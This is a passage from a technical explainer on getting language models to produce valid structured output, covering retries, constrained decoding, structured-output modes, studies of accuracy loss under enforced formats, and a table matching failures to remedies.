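Adding the error message gives the model new information, which can help when it keeps making the same mistake, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's code fences in Verma's study. The message should list every fault the program can find, or the model may fix the fence on the next attempt but leave a field too long.

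Retries add delay and cost. They also regenerate the answer, so a retry may fix the format but make a correct date wrong. When the payload is readable, repairing the original reply's formatting is safer than retrying.

Some failures require a change to the request settings, such as a higher token limit when a reply runs out of tokens. On Claude Fable 5.2, hidden reasoning is always on and can use up a low limit. Anthropic warns that telling the model not to deliberate doesn't prevent this at medium effort or above, and recommends raising the limit or lowering the effort setting.

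The program should also add the error message as a new turn and leave the earlier messages unchanged. Fable 5.2 returns an error if a program changes an earlier message and then sends back the reasoning that followed it, so cleaning up the failed reply before asking for a correction could trigger this error.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents format errors as the model writes, whereas the remedies so far either deal with a bad reply afterward or influence only its start or end. Before the model draws each token, software works out which tokens could come next in a valid reply and sets the probability of all others to zero.

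For a schema with one text field, `deadline`, and no optional spaces, the software could follow these steps:

| Text so far | What may come next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | `{` |
| `{` | `"deadline"` |
| `{"deadline"` | `:` |
| `{"deadline":` | An opening quotation mark |
| `{"deadline":"August 15th` | More text or the closing quotation mark |
| `{"deadline":"August 15th"` | `}` |
| `{"deadline":"August 15th"}` | The end-of-turn token |

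Each row is a state of an *automaton*. Deng, Kung and Peng (2025), in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, define an automaton as a set of states with a starting state, one or more accepting states, and a rule that gives the next state for each token. A reply is valid if it leads from the starting state to an accepting one. Only the last row is an accepting state, so the model can't end its turn anywhere else. (A real token may cover several pieces, such as `{"`, so the software has to test whole tokens against the state.)

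If $p(v)$ is the model's own probability for token $v$, and $Z$ is the total probability of all the allowed tokens, the new probability is

$$p_C(v) = \begin{cases} p(v)/Z & \text{if } v \text{ is allowed} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the probability that the model starts with `Here` is 0.7, with a code fence 0.2, and with `{` 0.1. Only `{` is allowed, so $Z$ is 0.1 and the probability of `{` becomes 1. After the closing quotation mark, `}` might have a probability of 0.97 and the end-of-turn token 0.03. The software blocks the end-of-turn token, so the model always writes the brace.

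This prevents preambles, code fences, missing or misnamed delimiters, nesting errors and closing remarks. The same kind of automaton can also enforce non-JSON formats, such as `<deadline>` tags, if the developer runs the model or the provider accepts custom grammars.

### What constrained decoding leaves and adds

Even when a grammar constrains the output, a token limit can cut off the reply before it is complete. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tasks, enforcing JSON raised the share of Qwen3.5-27B's replies that could be parsed from 82.4 to 93.8 percent. The grammar ruled out syntax errors, so the remaining 6.2 percent probably ran out of tokens.

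A loose grammar can even cause this failure. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to predict how groups of people would rate short texts, and tried to enforce JSON with vLLM, a widely used program for running models. In early trials, the model sometimes wrote line breaks until it reached the token limit. JSON allows any number of line breaks between its elements, so the constraint didn't block them. The team dropped the constraint. A grammar that allows at most one space or line break at a time would prevent the loop.

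A JSON grammar couldn't have fixed the worst remaining failures. On one dataset, only 86.2 percent of predictions followed the rules. The others often failed because the probabilities of eleven possible ratings didn't add up to exactly 1.

Constraints can also turn a visible failure into a hidden one. Suppose the field may contain only `August 15th` or `none`, and the model behaves as follows:

- It starts with `August` in 40 percent of replies and goes on to write `August 15th`.
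- It starts with `no` in the other 60 percent. In nine out of ten of these it would continue with `on`, for "noon on August 15th", and in the tenth with `ne`, for `none`.

Without constraints, 54 percent of replies fail the content check and 6 percent wrongly contain `none`. With constraints, the software allows `no` because it can lead to `none`, then blocks the `on` that would complete `noon`. The 54 percent that would have failed the check therefore also end as `none`, bringing the total to 60 percent. Every reply now parses, but the program misses the deadline ten times as often with no failed check to reveal the error.

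The software goes wrong here because it checks only whether a token can lead to a valid reply, not how likely the model is to write one from there. If the model's probabilities were restricted to complete valid replies, `none` would get only 6 in 46, or 13 percent. Researchers call methods that aim for this distribution *grammar-aligned decoding*. *The Format Tax* notes that sampling exactly from this distribution is intractable, so practical methods approximate it. In this example, a looser field with a content check afterwards would be safer.

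### Structured-output modes

Many providers offer constrained decoding as a setting. With Anthropic's Claude, the developer sends a JSON schema in the `output_config.format` field, and the reply contains JSON that matches it, such as `{"deadline": "August 15th"}`, instead of tagged text.

The first request with a new schema takes longer because the provider has to turn the schema into a grammar. Anthropic keeps the grammar for 24 hours after its last use. Its structured-output mode changes the prompt as well as the decoding, because it adds a system prompt that describes the format, which slightly increases the number of input tokens.

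The guarantee has exceptions. A refusal takes priority over the schema, and a reply that reaches the token limit may be incomplete, so the program still has to check the stop reason. Organizations that manage their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs on Fable 5.2, so they have to validate replies in their own code.

Field order can matter too. Anthropic's mode writes required fields before optional ones, whatever their order in the schema. If `reasoning` is optional and `answer` is required, the model writes the answer before the reasoning. Marking both as required keeps them in the schema's order.

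### Does enforcing a format make answers worse?

This dispute goes back to a 2024 study by Tam and colleagues, who tested restrictions to JSON, XML and YAML. They found that models reasoned worse under a required format, and that stricter formats worsened reasoning more. The company dottxt replied the same year that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained tests differed in other ways. Later results also conflict. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites one study in which a strictly enforced schema lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 percentage points, and another that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

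*The Format Tax*, by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, tests whether the harm comes from asking for a format or from blocking tokens. Models answered questions in mathematics, science and logic under three conditions: free text, a prompt that requested a format, and a similar prompt with constrained decoding. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. A correct answer counted even if the format was broken. The table shows averages for six open-weight models with hidden reasoning off.

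| Condition | Valid format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Not applicable | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for the format lowered scores by about 4 points, and enforcing it lowered them by a further 1.6. The request, the enforcement or both had a statistically significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format. In 36 of those, the effect was already significant with the request alone.

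The additional accuracy loss from enforcement was larger in some cases. On mathematics questions in JSON, SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 points from the request alone and 22.8 points with enforcement. These accuracy figures don't reflect that a strict program would have rejected 44 percent of the unenforced replies but only 8 percent of the enforced ones.

Three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano) lost little or no performance when the prompt requested a format. But when the researchers enforced XML, GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score fell by 59.4 points, and it filled the answer tag with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforcing JSON caused no such drop, and the older GPT-5-nano performed well with the same XML grammar. The researchers suspect that GPT-5.4-nano's training in structured output covered mainly JSON. Anyone who wants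 to enforce tags therefore has good reason to test the grammar or switch to JSON.

Nguyen and colleagues' study from October 2026 defends constrained decoding. It includes a proof for the case where the model has already finished its reasoning. Let $Y^*$ be the correct answer and $Z_t$ the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$ of that answer. Then

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

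If the grammar allows the correct answer, blocking other tokens can't make that answer less likely. Blocking divides the answer's probability by $Z_t$, the total probability of the allowed tokens, at each step $t$, and no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. For example, if $Z_t$ is 0.9 at one step and 1 at all the others, the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.45 to 0.50.

The proof doesn't guarantee fewer hidden errors. In the "noon" example, the correct answer stays at 40 percent, as the formula predicts, while the share of wrong but valid answers rises from 6 to 60 percent. The proof also doesn't cover reasoning that the model writes under the constraint, which the constraint may change.

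The experiments kept the prompt and the expected format the same and switched only the constraints on or off. One task was to join the last letters of four names. Llama3-8B scored 53.6 percent when it reasoned freely and then answered in JSON. Enforcing the JSON format did not change the score, because the model already wrote it correctly. Requiring exactly four letters raised the score to 71.0 percent. In a typical case, the model found the letters o, y, a and a but wrote "oya", and the constraint made it write "oyaa". Most of the gain came from this extra information about the answer rather than from the format.

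Constraining the output lowered accuracy when the allowed words differed from those in the prompt. Qwen3-4B classified 92.6 percent of film reviews correctly when the prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative". Its accuracy fell to 83.4 percent when the prompt stayed the same but the software allowed only alternatives such as "Good" and "Bad". A schema with a fixed list of values should therefore use the same words as the prompt.

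Both studies trace most of the loss to the request for a format. They differ on enforcement largely because they score replies differently. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in a broken format as wrong, so enforcing the format can raise scores a lot, but *The Format Tax* counts it as right, which leaves much less room for improvement. Nguyen and colleagues' scoring is closer to the situation of a developer whose program rejects every broken reply.

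### Solving first and formatting later

If asking for a format causes most of the loss in accuracy, it makes sense to let the model solve the problem before formatting the answer. The simplest method in *The Format Tax* used two calls, one to answer freely and one to convert the answer to the required format. Compared with a single call, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and reduced it in two. Turning on hidden reasoning improved accuracy in 43 and reduced it in 11.

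The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens, and the converter can damage the text. When Ruiz and colleagues had a separate model rearrange a chain of reasoning into steps, the model sometimes rephrased or shortened it. An instruction to keep the answer comprehensive, like the one in Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' rewriting experiment, may help.

DECO-G, a system by Deng and colleagues, separates the two jobs within one call. The language model's prompt describes only the task. A small statistical model, trained on more than a million of the language model's replies, estimates how likely each possible next token is to lead to a reply in the right format. The system multiplies this estimate by the language model's probability for that token. Because the estimate accounts for the rest of the reply, the system should be less likely to choose `no` in the "noon" example.

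The test used arithmetic word problems. The natural-language format required the phrase "The final answer is". The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase requested | 82.3% | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Phrase requested and enforced | 81.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| JSON requested | 51.8% | 74.8% | 61.4% |
| JSON requested and enforced | 75.7% | 79.0% | 90.6% |
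| DECO-G, with the phrase | 85.2% | 88.6% | 91.7% |

Enforcing JSON helped all three models, probably because many of the unenforced replies had the wrong format. Enforcing the phrase, which the models nearly always wrote anyway, lowered scores by 1 to 2 points. DECO-G did best, but it beat a plain request for the phrase by only 1.2 to 5.0 points, and Deng and colleagues used a stronger setting for the two Qwen models. DECO-G also requires access to the model's probabilities and a separately trained helper, which is far too much work for a task as simple as extracting a date.

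None of these studies measured a task as simple as the deadline request. *The Format Tax* suggests that simple extraction may lose less accuracy, since it needs little reasoning. For harder tasks, hidden reasoning or a second call is the easier way to protect accuracy.

### Choosing a remedy

The cheapest remedy depends on the fault in the log:

| Failure | Cheapest adequate remedy |
|---|---|
| Preamble, code fence or closing remark around a complete payload | A tolerant parser, followed by a content check |
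| Several drafts in tags | A parser that reads the last complete pair, with no stop sequence |
| Missing closing tag after a short payload | A stop sequence or a parser that reads to the end of the text, with the stop reason logged and the content checked |
| Missing closing tag after a list or long text | A retry, because the model may have abandoned the payload |
| Closing tag with the wrong name | The stop sequence `</`, if the payload contains no tags |
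| Reply cut off by the token limit | A higher limit or less reasoning effort |
| Occasional broken JSON or nesting errors | A retry with the error message |
| Frequent broken JSON or nesting errors | A flatter format, then a structured-output mode |
| Endless line breaks under a constraint | A grammar that limits spaces and line breaks |
| Refusal | Separate handling, based on the stop reason |
| Question instead of an answer | A permitted value such as "unclear" |
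| Correct format with an impossible value | A content check and a retry |
| Correct format with a plausible but wrong value | No format remedy; the developer has to test accuracy separately |
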